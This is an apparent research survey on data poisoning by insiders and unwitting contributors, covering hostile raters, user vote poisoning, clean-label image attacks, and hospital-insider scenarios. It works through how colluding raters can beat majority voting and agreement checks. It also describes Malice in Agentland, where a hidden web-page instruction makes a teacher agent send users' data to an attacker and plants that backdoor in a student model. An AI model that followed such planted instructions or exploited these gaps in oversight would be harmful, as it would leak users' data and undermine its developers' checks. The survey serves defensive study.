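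This seems to conflict with Rando and Tramèr's success at 5% under PPO. A likely reason is that, for simplicity, they also put their poisoned comparisons into the fine-tuning data. They state that the attack works without this step, but the later results make that doubtful for newer models. A rater is probably more dangerous if the company also uses the rater's preferred answers as fine-tuning examples. In the 2026 tests, two attackers working separately with different triggers gained little from each other, so the combined attack requires one person who can poison both datasets, or two people who cooperate.

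Other research looks for the most damaging labels to flip. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) describes how to reduce a planned attack to fewer flips that would produce the same reward model. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) selects a few comparisons to flip in a fixed dataset. An ordinary rater could seldom carry out such a plan because most of the chosen comparisons would go to other people, but an employee who can edit the finished dataset could do it in minutes. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes versions of DPO that tolerate a limited number of flipped labels, malicious or not, but a company would still have to guess how many to expect.

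Some training needs no ratings, because a program can check whether code runs or a sum is right. For work that a program can't easily check, companies now buy grading rubrics, which are lists of criteria for scoring an answer. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* gives the example of consultants and designers who write a rubric for slide presentations. Writing a rubric gives a contractor more influence than rating answers does, because a bad criterion affects every answer the rubric scores, while a false judgement spoils only one comparison.

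### A user who presses "thumbs up"

Some companies also train on votes from ordinary users. These users can't write the model's answers, but they can prompt it for answers to vote on. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) had a simulated user tell the model to flip a coin and give a false statement on heads and a true one on tails. The user then voted for the false answers and against the true ones.

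In one test, the false statements described an invented animal called a wag. The researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 votes, of which 200 were poisoned. Before the attack, the model chose the false description in 5% of multiple-choice questions. Afterwards it did so in 51%, or in 65% if the poisoned prompts had also included the question "What is a Wag?" But when the researchers asked the model directly what a wag was, it gave its old answer. Even with 5,000 poisoned votes out of 10,000, it repeated the falsehood only 16% of the time.

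An attack on computer code worked better. After 200 poisoned votes, the model switched off an important security check in 60% of the programs it wrote for open-ended requests. Hillel and colleagues suggest that votes can strengthen what a model already knows how to do more easily than they can teach it a new fact. Most of these tests used a training method designed for single votes. With DPO instead, the false description of the wag appeared in only 11% of multiple-choice tests. The researchers call the effects comparable, but the effect under DPO is much weaker.

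The number of poisoned votes mattered more than their share, as it did for the backdoors Souly and colleagues tested. With false financial news, 100 poisoned votes among 10,000 clean ones produced a 73% success rate in multiple-choice tests, compared with 34% with no poison. Rando and Tramèr had guessed that the share mattered more, but neither they nor Bowen and colleagues varied the size of the dataset.

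One determined person could easily cast a hundred votes, but a company could filter out most of them by capping the votes it uses from each account and discarding conversations in which the user dictated the answer. Hillel and colleagues could test only open models and don't know what safeguards commercial services apply.

### User, contractor and staff rater

Contractors face more checks than anonymous users. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), describes a writer, identified by the pseudonym Katya, who took work with the data-labelling firm Mercor. An AI program interviewed her by video. She then had to sign a contract, accept a background check and install monitoring software on her computer. She joined several hundred people who wrote prompts, ideal answers and grading criteria, which other workers reviewed. Nobody told her which company's model she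 was training.

Some attacks are harder for a contractor, who may plant a trigger and never learn which chatbot to try it on or whether the client kept the data. An anonymous user at least knows which model they are talking to. A staff rater at the AI company may know the model, the training schedule and how the company checks ratings.

| | Anonymous user | Contractor at a labelling firm | Staff rater |
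|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Often only an email address or phone number | Interview, contract and perhaps a background check | Normal hiring checks |
| Volume limits | A cap per account, which extra accounts can evade | Paid hours and the tasks on offer | Working hours, unless the job includes bulk editing |
| Knowledge of the task | The product, but not whether training uses the vote | Detailed instructions, but perhaps not the client | Instructions, model and possibly the checks |
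| If caught | Probably loses the account | Loses the contract and perhaps future work; the firm could sue | Dismissal, and possibly a lawsuit or prosecution |

People whose names are on file face a real risk of legal action. Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025) reports that Scale AI, another labelling firm, sued a former executive for allegedly taking more than 100 confidential documents to Mercor. That case concerns trade secrets. Proving that a rater lied would be harder, because a rater can always claim to have made an honest mistake.

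The threat of losing the work may also deter contractors less than staff. Katya's project stopped two days after she joined, and a manager later announced that it was cancelled. According to Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, one client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and workers went unpaid for tasks that overran. Rushed raters make more honest mistakes, which make a dishonest rater's deliberate errors harder to spot.

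### Overlapping ratings and hidden tests

A company can have several people rate the same item and use the majority's choice. Suppose that three independent raters, drawn at random from a large pool, judge each item, and that a hostile group makes up 5% of the pool. The group controls an item if it holds at least two of the three places. With *p* = 0.05, the probability is

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ ≈ 0.7%

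In a dataset of 100,000 items, the group would control about 725 with three raters per item, compared with 5,000 with only one. Using three raters triples the cost of rating. Using five would reduce the group's share to about 0.1%, at five times the original cost.

This calculation assumes that honest raters always vote correctly. Suppose the choice is difficult and honest raters get it wrong a quarter of the time. The majority of three honest raters would be wrong on 15.6% of items, and the hostile group would raise this to 20%. The group spoils an extra 4.4% of items instead of 0.7%, because a single member can win the vote if one honest rater makes a mistake. Majority voting therefore protects well against an attacker who prefers blatantly harmful answers but poorly against one who exploits close calls.

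It also fails if the group can choose its items. Suppose 1,000 raters each judge 300 of the 100,000 items, so that every item gets three votes. The 50 hostile raters have 15,000 votes. If they put two members on every item they attack, they control 7,500 items, or 7.5% of the dataset. That is more than they would control if each item had only one rater, and more than the 5% that Rando and Tramèr's attack needed. The members don't need to exchange lists of items, because they can recognize the ones to flip by the trigger in the prompt. The company's software should therefore assign items at random and limit how many a rater may skip, since a rater who can skip freely can wait for items that contain the trigger.

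Letting raters judge their own prompts has a similar effect. If an attacker writes a prompt and automatically gets one of the three places, the group needs only one of the other two and has an almost 10% chance of getting it.

Quotas limit the damage that one account can do. If each account is capped at 200 ratings, an attacker would need 11 accounts to reach Rando and Tramèr's 5%, but only four to poison 1.5% of the same dataset for DPO. A quota works only if each account belongs to a different person, which is easier to ensure at a firm that interviews its raters than on a website where anyone can register.

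Hidden test questions are ordinary-looking items for which the company already knows the right answer. They catch careless raters and anyone who flips every label. A rater who flips labels only on prompts containing a secret trigger will pass every test question that lacks the trigger. Tests also lose their value if raters share the answers, and a staff rater who helps write them can recognise every one.

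Rater-agreement scores measure how often a person's choices match those of others who judged the same items. Selective attackers are hard to detect with these scores too. In the example where honest raters are right three-quarters of the time, two of them agree on 62.5% of items. A rater who deliberately gives the wrong answer on one item in 20 would score about two percentage points lower, a gap that chance alone can produce over 300 items. A cut-off that caught half of such raters would also flag about one honest rater in five.

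Collusion can hide even a rater who lies on every item. If each attacker always shares items with one accomplice and one honest rater, they agree with the accomplice every time and with the honest rater a quarter of the time. Their average agreement is therefore 62.5%, the same as an honest rater's. A company would do better to look for pairs of raters who agree unusually often with each other and unusually rarely with everyone else. Assigning items at random makes such pairs rare.

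### Mercor and the limits of a customer's control

These checks all assume that the votes reach the AI company as the raters cast them. When a labelling firm collects the votes, its administrators and software can also change them. A March 2026 breach involving Mercor, which supplies several leading AI companies, showed how many parties an AI company may have to trust.

Mercor used LiteLLM, a free software library that connects programs to AI services. According to TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages*, an attacker took over a LiteLLM maintainer's account and published two malicious versions on 24 March. These versions collected passwords, access keys and cloud credentials from the computers that ran them. LiteLLM's developers believe the attack probably began with Trivy, a security scanner used in their release process, which attackers had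 corrupted five days earlier.

Mercor confirmed that it was one of thousands of companies affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data and published samples that appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors. Unconfirmed reports suggested that customers' datasets and details of their secret projects might also have been exposed. Mercor finished its investigation by June and told its contractors in a *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) that the incident had affected their personal information.

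These accounts describe theft, and none reports altered training data. But stolen credentials can let an intruder change data as well as copy it. TechInformed notes that Mercor's projects can use the messaging service Slack and the shared document tools Airtable and Notion. An intruder who could edit a project's instructions might cause hundreds of honest contractors to give wrong ratings. Their agreement scores would still be high, because they would all be following the same instructions. Overlapping ratings would also offer no protection if the intruder could edit the votes before delivery, because all three votes on an item would be in the same file.

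An AI company can apply least privilege to its own accounts but can't see which libraries its supplier installs. Meta paused its work with Mercor to investigate, a company spokesman confirmed in a newspaper extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors data handling*. Other customers seem to have stayed. In July, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among them and reported that Mercor was discussing double its valuation from the previous October.

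A customer that keeps its supplier can still check the work. It can add its own test items without telling the firm which they are, and have its own staff re-rate a random sample. A stable code for each rater would let it compare individuals without learning their names. It can also send each item to raters at three different firms, so that a breach at one can't decide the majority. That means three contracts and three sets of instructions to keep consistent, and the firms may still recruit some of the same people.

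## Unwitting contributors: honest people and tools that pass on poisoned data

Overlapping ratings and hidden test questions can expose a contractor who gives false answers, but not one who gives the right answer about material that an outsider has altered. They also can't expose a program that records whatever is on a website, or a clinician who writes down a history that a patient has faked. Because the pipeline treats these contributors as trusted sources, it accepts the bad data they pass on and attributes it to them.

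### A correct label on an altered picture

In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters a picture and lets an honest person label it. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) named the attack in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. Suppose an outsider wants the dog and parrot classifier to mistake one photograph of a dog, the target, for a parrot. The outsider takes an ordinary photograph of a parrot, changes its pixels slightly and posts it online. A crawler collects it, and a labeller correctly labels it "parrot". After training, the model classifies the target dog as a parrot but classifies other dogs as before. The attacker never alters the target photograph, so there is no trigger to look for.

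The attack exploits the way a neural network represents pictures. Its layers turn each picture into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer uses these numbers to separate dogs from parrots. Each picture is then a point in "feature space", with dogs clustered on one side of a boundary and parrots on the other. Two pictures that look quite different to a person can be close together in this space. Shafahi and colleagues searched for a picture *x* that minimises

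‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*t*)‖² + *β*‖*x* − *b*‖²

where *t* is the target dog, *b* is the original parrot photograph and *f* gives a picture's features. The first term pulls the altered picture towards the target dog in feature space. The second keeps its pixels close to those of the original parrot, and *β* sets how much that matters. To a labeller the result looks like a parrot, but its features are almost those of the target dog. During training, the boundary has to move until this point is on the parrot side, and the target dog, which is right beside it, usually ends up there too.

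The researchers first tested a network already trained on a large image collection, retraining only its last layer on 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish. A single poisoned picture succeeded in all 1,099 trials, each with a different target, and accuracy on other pictures fell by only 0.2% on average. The researchers warn that this task was unusually easy to attack. The last layer had more adjustable weights than there were training examples, so it could fit any example, however odd.

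When the researchers retrained every layer of a smaller network, a single poisoned picture failed because the early layers adjusted until its features were back among those of its own class. They then used about 50 poisoned pictures and blended a faint copy of the target into each. This worked about 60% of the time when the target was a bird and the poisoned pictures showed dogs. Cinà and colleagues write that this kind of attack can be used only in fine-tuning, because updating the feature layers removes the overlap. Their claim fits the single-picture attack but is too strong for the 50-picture version, which could work even when every layer was retrained.

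Shafahi and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the network's parameters, which is realistic if a company starts from a public model. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a recent successor, doesn't need this knowledge. It plants a backdoor with a fixed pattern that makes neighbouring pixels alternately lighter and darker, by at most 10 of 255 brightness levels. The researchers added the pattern to 20 of 50,000 training pictures and left the labels correct. Afterwards, adding the pattern to pictures of other classes made the model assign 95.7% of them to the attacker's chosen class. With only one poisoned training picture, the success rate was 74.4%.

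Those pictures were only 32 pixels wide. With larger photographs, the attack needed 520 poisoned pictures to reach 83.8%. Those 520 made up 0.4% of the dataset but 40% of the chosen class, a share that an outsider could seldom supply. None of the defences that Yang and colleagues tested consistently removed the backdoor without a substantial loss of accuracy.

*SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned data, points out that clean-label poison survives inspections that would immediately expose a flipped label. Paying three people to label each picture doesn't help, because all three will correctly say "parrot". Limiting how many pictures the company takes from one source would hinder an attacker who needs 50, but not one who needs a single picture. Provenance records are more useful, but only after somebody has discovered the attack.

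Text can carry poison in a similar way. Draganov and colleagues told a model to love a particular person, country or religion and to answer questions briefly. They removed every answer that seemed to refer to the subject or show fondness for it. The remaining answers included "59°" in reply to a request to convert 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit. Other models trained on these answers still picked up the preference. After training on 20,000 answers from a model that favoured Ronald Reagan, Qwen3-14B showed the preference on 96% of test questions of the form "Name your favourite...", although Gemma-4-12B did so on only 6%.

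A filter model given an exact description of the attack didn't reliably stop it, and neither did having another model rewrite every answer. All the answers in these datasets came from the biased model, except when the researchers deliberately varied the mixture, so the result is most relevant to a company that takes a whole dataset from one supplier. A reviewer could read every answer without finding a fault, so the company needs to know which model wrote the answers and on whose instructions.

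### An honest agent on a poisoned page

The unwitting contributor can also be software, such as an AI agent that browses websites and calls other programs. Human demonstrations of these tasks are expensive, so developers often record a strong model (the teacher) doing them and train a cheaper model (the student) on the recordings. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri et al., 2025) tested three ways to plant a backdoor in the student.

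In the first, direct data poisoning, a hostile supplier provides finished recordings, some of which are poisoned. In the second, the supplier provides a starting model that already contains the backdoor, and the developer trains it further on clean data. In the third, environment poisoning, the attacker has no access to the dataset and controls only a web page or tool that the teacher uses.

In environment poisoning, the attacker hides an instruction in the page's code to send the user's details to the attacker's server. People don't see the instruction, but the teacher does. The teacher follows it and then continues with its task, while the software records everything. In the web experiment, two further models described each recording and judged its quality, but poisoned recordings still got through. The student then learned to send the details as part of the task. A single prompt injection,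 as in the Qwen case, thus becomes a permanent part of the student's behavior.

The researchers used two standard tests, one in which agents handle customer requests with software tools and one in which they navigate websites. The table shows how often the student sent out the user's data when the trigger was present.

| Route | Customer requests | Websites |
|---|---|---|
| Direct data poisoning | 97.1% with 100 poisoned examples (2.5%) | 99.1% with 454 (1%) |
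| Backdoored starting model | Above 90% after further training on clean data | 100% after further training on clean data |
| Environment poisoning | 100% with 200 (5%) | 91.7% with 1,242 (2.3%) |

In the customer-request test of direct poisoning, 40 poisoned examples had no effect and 80 gave a success rate of 1%, but 100 were nearly always enough. The backdoored starting models are less realistic because a quarter to a half of their earlier training data was poisoned.

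For environment poisoning, the trigger was the hidden instruction itself, so some students might have followed it even without the poisoned training. The researchers found that without that training, the instruction worked 17% of the time on customer requests and 41% on websites. Most of the effect therefore came from the training. The poisoned students were also much better at their proper tasks than the models they started from. Their success rate on customer requests rose from 22.6% to 43.8%, so a developer who saw that score would have been pleased with the new data.

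Boisvert and colleagues screened the recordings with four guardrail models, built to flag harmful content. AprielGuard had the best result, catching 69.3% of the poisoned website recordings and flagging no harmless ones, but it caught only 9.7% of the poisoned customer requests. GPT-OSS-Safeguard caught 20.8% of the poisoned customer requests but also flagged 50.3% of the harmless ones, largely because customer records are full of addresses and card numbers. At those rates, it would remove about 42 poisoned recordings and 1,900 good ones from a dataset of 4,000 recordings with 200 poisoned.

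The researchers conclude that enough poison would survive even the strictest filter. For the website attack, they calculate that 372 poisoned recordings would remain, compared with the 225 at which direct poisoning first had an effect. They infer this from tests with a different trigger, so it shows only that the filtered data might still be dangerous. Guardrails that monitored the student model after training did little better. With one running, the website attack still succeeded 84.6% of the time.

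A developer has better options than judging whether each recording looks malicious. If every recorded step includes the page or tool the teacher was using, the developer can delete everything that came from a compromised source. The teacher can also practise on the developer's own copies of websites, although it will encounter less variety. Blocking unapproved outgoing addresses during collection would stop this particular leak, and the developer can discard any recording that contains a blocked attempt. The researchers placed the hidden instructions in the teacher's path themselves, so it is unclear how often a teacher would encounter a hostile page in practice.

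### Crowd workers who paste in a chatbot's answers

Data can be unfit for training even when nobody has attacked it. Companies and researchers who want to know how people write pay crowd workers, who take small tasks through websites, to write text. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, tested how much of this text comes from people. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a dollar to summarise the abstract of a medical paper, a tedious task that a chatbot can do in seconds.

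The researchers collected 46 summaries from 44 workers. To detect chatbot use, they trained a classifier on summaries that people had written in an earlier study and on ChatGPT summaries of the same abstracts. It classed 21 of the new summaries (46%) as machine-written, or 15 (33%) with a much stricter cut-off. The researchers had also recorded keystrokes, and the classifier labelled as human all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting. The 33–46% estimate is well known, but the sample was small, and the margins of error run from 20% to 61%.

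A follow-up with 168 workers on Prolific, a site designed for academic research, similarly estimated use at about a third. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, then tried to reduce it. Among 720 more workers, estimated use was 27.6% without precautions and 15.9% when the researchers directly asked workers not to use a chatbot and showed the abstract as an image, which nobody could copy as text.

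Newer measurements vary widely by platform. In summer 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk. They looked mainly for people who copied the questions and pasted in long answers, and also counted those who admitted using AI. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. These figures can't show whether chatbot use has risen or fallen since 2023, because the task and the detection method were both different. Each group had only about 50 people, so the Prolific figure represents four people.

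In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected free text from crowd workers. Of those 100, 38 had used such studies to train machine-learning models, and 44 had seen signs that workers had used chatbots. Nine of the 155 said they had used AI to answer the survey itself.

### Contamination is different from an attack

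Workers who paste in chatbot answers have no common aim, unlike a poisoner, who chooses altered records that together teach the model a particular behaviour. There is therefore no planted behaviour to search for, but the data no longer represents people. In the Prolific study, the summaries classed as machine-written resembled one another much more than the human ones did. They also kept more of the key terms from the original abstracts (40% compared with 31%), so a buyer who checked only for accuracy would have preferred them.

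Most of these workers probably thought they were doing the job properly. The tasks behind both 2023 estimates had no rule about chatbots, and the researchers warn against equating chatbot use with cheating. Workers who agree not to use a chatbot and then use one anyway are at fault, and they fit CISA's description of negligence better than that of an unwitting contributor. Still, they want to finish sooner and don't mean to harm the model.

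Vetting is therefore a poor defence. Xu and Malkin accepted only people with an approval rate above 98% on their crowdsourcing platform, about as much vetting as such sites offer, and still flagged most of the participants from Mechanical Turk. A background check would be no better at finding the labeller who correctly labels an altered image of a parrot, and it can't be run on an agent. Monitoring for signs of hostility also fails, because these contributors aren't hostile.

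Monitoring can also lead companies to punish the wrong people. Cinà and colleagues recommend audit trails so that a company can identify malicious users after an attack and exclude them or reduce their privileges. In a clean-label attack, an investigator who checked only the labelling log would exclude a careful worker and leave the real source in place. The signs of chatbot use are unreliable too. Of the 44 researchers who told Velutharambath and colleagues that they had seen it, 64% had treated unusually fast work as a sign. But in Xu and Malkin's survey, the suspected chatbot users took longer than the others, with a median of about ten minutes compared with six, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. Seventeen of the 44 researchers had blocked workers, and seven had withheld payment.

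### Task design and reports without blame

Changing the task is more promising, though every measure has drawbacks. Requesters can state which kinds of help are allowed, such as correcting grammar, and ask workers to declare any they use. After Xu and Malkin asked people on Prolific to avoid AI, the share they flagged fell from 8% to zero, but the sample was so small that this could be chance. In the 2023 experiment, a direct request reduced the number of key terms in the human-written summaries. Blocking copy and paste had a worse effect on Mechanical Turk, where 29% of participants then gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policy. Blocking also removes the best evidence of chatbot use. Many of the researchers surveyed by Velutharambath and colleagues favoured short, meaningful tasks, which give people less reason to take shortcuts.

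Labellers also need an easy way to report a problem. Shafahi and colleagues found that a target blended in at 30% opacity was often hard to see in small pictures, but at 50% it was noticeable. A labeller who notices a faint bird in a photograph of a dog can't report it if the form offers only "dog" and "parrot". A third button, "something looks wrong", would add little work. If labellers pressed it for 1% of 100,000 pictures and each report took a minute to check, checking them all would take about 17 hours. Nearly all the reports would be false alarms, so the company would have to make sure that nobody's pay or rating suffered for making them.

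If an engineer expects to be dismissed for admitting that a crawl included a bad site or that a script exposed a token, the affected data will probably stay in use longer. In a blame-free system, the company removes the data first and doesn't punish anyone who reports an error promptly.

The evidence that people will admit using AI when promised no penalty is weak. Xu and Malkin told participants that admitting it wouldn't affect their pay. None of the 150 people on Prolific admitted it, not even the five whose copying and pasting looked suspicious. On Mechanical Turk, 39% did, but some of them may have been clicking at random. In the 2023 experiment, only 11 of the 31 workers with the clearest signs of chatbot use admitted it. Employees who know their managers may be more willing to trust such a promise than strangers paid a dollar or two, but these studies didn't test that.

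### The honest mistake as an excuse

A malicious insider can exploit this leniency. Suppose an engineer at the classifier company prepares altered parrot pictures at home, posts them on a hobby site under another name and adds the site to the crawler's list. The log shows a routine addition. If anybody finds the poison, the engineer can say the pictures fooled everyone, including the labellers, and an innocent colleague who had added the site would say the same. Two-person approval helps little, because the second person sees only an ordinary site full of parrots.

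A labeller's mistakes sometimes fit an attack too well to be random. Suppose a labeller has made 40 errors, and 1% of the pictures in the queue show a yellow sticker. If the errors were random, fewer than one would be expected on a stickered picture, and ten would be almost impossible. There may still be an innocent explanation, such as the sticker tending to hide a bird's beak. An investigator also has to think of checking for stickers. Testing a thousand features of the pictures, with a 1% chance of a false alarm on each, should be expected to produce about ten suspicious patterns even in an honest person's work. Counting errors can't reveal clean-label poison, because its labels are correct.

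An investigator can instead look at how often a person has brought in bad sources, adjusted for how much data that person handles, since an engineer who approves most of the crawler's sites will have approved most of the bad ones. Protection for honest mistakes can cover an error that somebody reports, but not a deleted log entry or a false account of where the data came from.

The company can act before it determines the engineer's intent. It can remove the source, retrain the model if necessary and require independent checks on any new sites the engineer proposes. These steps take up some of an honest engineer's time, but they also remove the access that a dishonest one would need to try again.

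## Hospital staff with routine access to clinical training data

Hospitals create most of their records to treat patients, but somebody may later use them to train a model. A technician who stores an X-ray may therefore also be supplying training data, often without knowing it. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, argue that this routine access is the most feasible way to poison a medical model. They reviewed 41 security studies and used them to write eight hypothetical attack scenarios, but didn't attack any real system.

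### An attacker with an ordinary hospital job

Abtahi and colleagues describe the typical attacker as a radiology technician, pathology worker, records clerk, data analyst or research coordinator. This person can add data through normal work and knows roughly what kind of model the hospital uses, but can't access its code, the training computers or the software that runs the finished model. Possible goals include harming a particular group of patients, sabotaging the hospital's AI and helping a competitor.

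Hospitals can't restrict access as tightly as an AI company could. Yeng, Nweke and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, explain that staff often have a "break-the-glass" right to open records in an emergency, because a patient could die if a record stayed locked. The hospital checks for abuse afterwards. Yeng and colleagues tested software to automate this check on simulated logs. In one set of tests, the best precision was 0.655, so about one alert in three was false. In another, which classified behaviour as malicious or non-malicious, precision reached 0.998. But even software that worked this well on real logs would probably miss a technician who stores altered X-rays, because the log would show the expected account storing images of the right patients at the usual time.

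Staff may need immediate access to the archive that doctors use in an emergency, but training data isn't needed urgently. A hospital could copy images into a separate training store after a delay and give technicians no access to it. Images altered before copying would still reach the store, but the hospital would have time to check them, and the technician who altered them couldn't remove the evidence later.

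Money is a weaker motive for poisoning than for theft. According to a Verizon report cited by Yeng and colleagues, insiders caused more than half of health care data breaches, and about 83% of the culprits wanted money. A thief can sell patient records, but poisoning a model makes money only for someone who gains from its mistakes.

### Altered images in a radiology archive

In Abtahi and colleagues' first scenario, a hospital regularly retrains a pneumonia detector on X-rays from its image archive. An insider adds 250 to 300 altered images to a training set of a million. The retrained model then misses pneumonia more often in one demographic group. Doctors already know that medical AI can work less well for some groups, so they may blame ordinary bias and not suspect tampering.

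The researchers estimate that detection would take six to 12 months. Elsewhere they give general estimates of six to 24 months and of 12 to 24 months or more. All three are based on expert judgement, since there is no real case to measure. They rate their confidence in this scenario as medium, meaning that studies in related fields support it. None of the eight scenarios has a high rating.

If an X-ray's label comes from a radiologist's report, the technician may not control it and would need clean-label poison, like the altered parrot photograph. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) tested six such attacks on photographs under the same conditions. With 250 poisoned images and a network trained from scratch, success rates ranged from 0% to 44%. When the researchers retrained only the last layer of an existing network, the best attack always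 worked if the attacker had that exact network, but it worked only 10.5% of the time if the victim used a different one. The lower rate is the relevant one for a technician who knows only the general type of model.

Targeting a demographic group causes another difficulty, because the clean data also contains correct examples from that group. Suppose the group accounts for a tenth of the million X-rays, and a tenth of those show pneumonia. The model then learns from 10,000 correct examples of pneumonia in that group, compared with 250 altered images. A few hundred images would probably have much less effect here than in an attack using a secret trigger phrase, which no clean data contradicts because it appears only in the poisoned records.

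An artificial mark on the image would avoid this problem. A technician is unusually well placed to use one because they can both supply training images and take the scans that the finished model will read. But the model would fail only on marked scans, so the errors would follow that technician's shifts and be easier to trace.

### What the cited experiments tested

Abtahi and colleagues say that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise health care AI, typically with a success rate of at least 60%. Their main sources include *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which they cite in its later journal version, and *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023). They also cite Rando and Tramèr's work on hostile raters. The table compares four of their entries with the original experiments.

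| Entry in the health care paper | Source cited | What the source tested |
|---|---|---|
| Language models for clinical notes and diagnosis: 250–500 samples, 60–80% success | Wan and colleagues | Reviews and online comments; 100 poisoned examples among about 5,000 gave 92.8% success with false labels and 55.6% with correct ones |
| Language models trained jointly by several hospitals: 250 samples, at least 60% success | Wan and colleagues | No joint training between institutions |
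| Clinical decision support: 100–250 samples, 60–75% success | Rando and Tramèr | A general chatbot; about 210 comparisons misled the reward model, but the final model needed about 2,100 |
| Radiology and pathology images: 100–500 samples, 70–95% success | Gu and colleagues | Handwritten digits and traffic signs, with an attacker who controlled the training |

Several of Abtahi and colleagues' claims don't match the studies cited for them. They cite *BadNets* for the claim that an attack takes about the same number of poisoned images whether a model is trained on 10,000 images or a million. The 2017 version of *BadNets* makes no such comparison, and its attack on digit recognition worked with 10% of the data poisoned. Abtahi and colleagues also cite a 2018 paper on vision transformers, a type of model introduced in 2020. They do state that the tests were laboratory benchmarks, and they refer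 readers to a supplementary list of sources that may account for some of the numbers.

Abtahi and colleagues base their central claim, that the number of poisoned samples matters rather than their share, mainly on Souly and colleagues, who tested only language models. The pre-training attack in that study failed with 100 documents, so the lower end of "100 to 500" is too low for that attack. Abtahi and colleagues also cite Schwarzschild and colleagues, who kept the poison share at 1%, varied the size of the dataset and found no consistent trend. This shows that the share is a poor measure of an attack, but not that a fixed number of images is enough.

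### An experiment with false medical articles

Researchers have also tested data poisoning on medical topics. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* uses breast cancer as a case study. In the best-known experiment, published in Nature Medicine in 2025, Alber, Yang and colleagues planted false medical information in a popular dataset for training language models, according to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary on the US government patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet.

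Tangermann reports in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation* that researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with misinformation about vaccines. This increased harmful content by 4.8%. The researchers used AI to generate the 2,000 articles of misinformation for $5. The corrupted models did as well as clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks, so a hospital that chose a model by its test scores would not have noticed the damage. TechSpot adds that at the same share, more than 7% of the model's answers contained incorrect information. That figure is harder to interpret, because models trained on clean data also make mistakes.

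This attack had no trigger, and an outsider could carry it out by putting the articles online. The researchers estimated that a similar attack on a model trained on two trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles and cost under $100. That is 20 times as many articles for 20 times as much text, so they assumed that the required share stays the same, unlike in the fixed-count result. They may be right, because changing what a model says about vaccines in general means outweighing all the accurate text on the subject. Even so, the attack would be cheap, and the harder part would be getting 40,000 articles through the developer's filters.

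Alber and colleagues propose checking a model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between things such as drugs and diseases. NYU Langone, the researchers' own institution, reports that the check caught 91.9% of the harmful content in a simulation, but doesn't say how many correct answers it flagged. The check works without access to the training data, so a hospital could apply it to a model it has bought. However, it may flag a sound new treatment as an error until somebody adds the treatment to the database. It also wouldn't help with the pneumonia detector, because "no pneumonia" is a possible finding and only the X-ray can show that it is wrong.

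### One hospital among fifty

Abtahi and colleagues give an example in which 50 institutions each contribute 20,000 records, and one institution's records include 250 poisoned ones. The poisoned records are 0.025% of the combined dataset. The paper calls them "entirely invisible to statistical anomaly detection", but that is true at most for someone who checks only the combined dataset. They are 1.25% of that hospital's contribution. If one technician supplied 2,000 of the hospital's images, including all the poisoned ones, they are one in eight of that technician's images.

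If each hospital checked a random sample of 300 records, the sample from the affected hospital would have about a 98% chance of including at least one poisoned record. At two minutes a record, each hospital would spend ten hours on the check. The check only works if the reviewer can recognise a poisoned record, which is doubtful for clean-label images.

In practice, hospitals may not combine their records at all. In federated learning, each hospital trains a copy of a shared model on its own data and sends only the model's parameters to a coordinator, who averages them. If hospital *k* has *n*ₖ of the *n* records and its copy has parameters *w*ₖ, the new shared model is

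*w* = Σ (*n*ₖ/*n*) *w*ₖ

If 50 hospitals contribute equally to the shared model, each hospital's copy counts for 2%. The 250 records affect the shared model only through one of these copies, so results from models trained on a single combined dataset may not apply.

An attacker who controls the hospital's training computer is much more dangerous, because they can send any parameters. Abtahi and colleagues include this possibility in their federated scenario, in which the shared model learns to misclassify rare cancers, but their typical technician doesn't have that control. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) points out that the coordinator often weights each participant by the number of records it declares. If one of the 50 hospitals falsely declared 980,000 records, it would have as much weight as the other 49 combined.

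One attacker can also pose as many participants (a Sybil attack). The same paper proposes a registry that admits only participants with verified identities. The registry would keep out fake hospitals, but not a real one with a hostile employee or a hacked training computer.

The coordinator can also ignore parameters that differ too much from the others, for instance by taking the median instead of the average. Abtahi and colleagues say that such methods are inadequate against sophisticated attackers, who keep their changes within the normal range, yet recommend them as the main defence for this scenario. The methods may also penalise honest hospitals with unusual patients. A children's hospital would send different parameters, and ignoring them would make the model worse for children.

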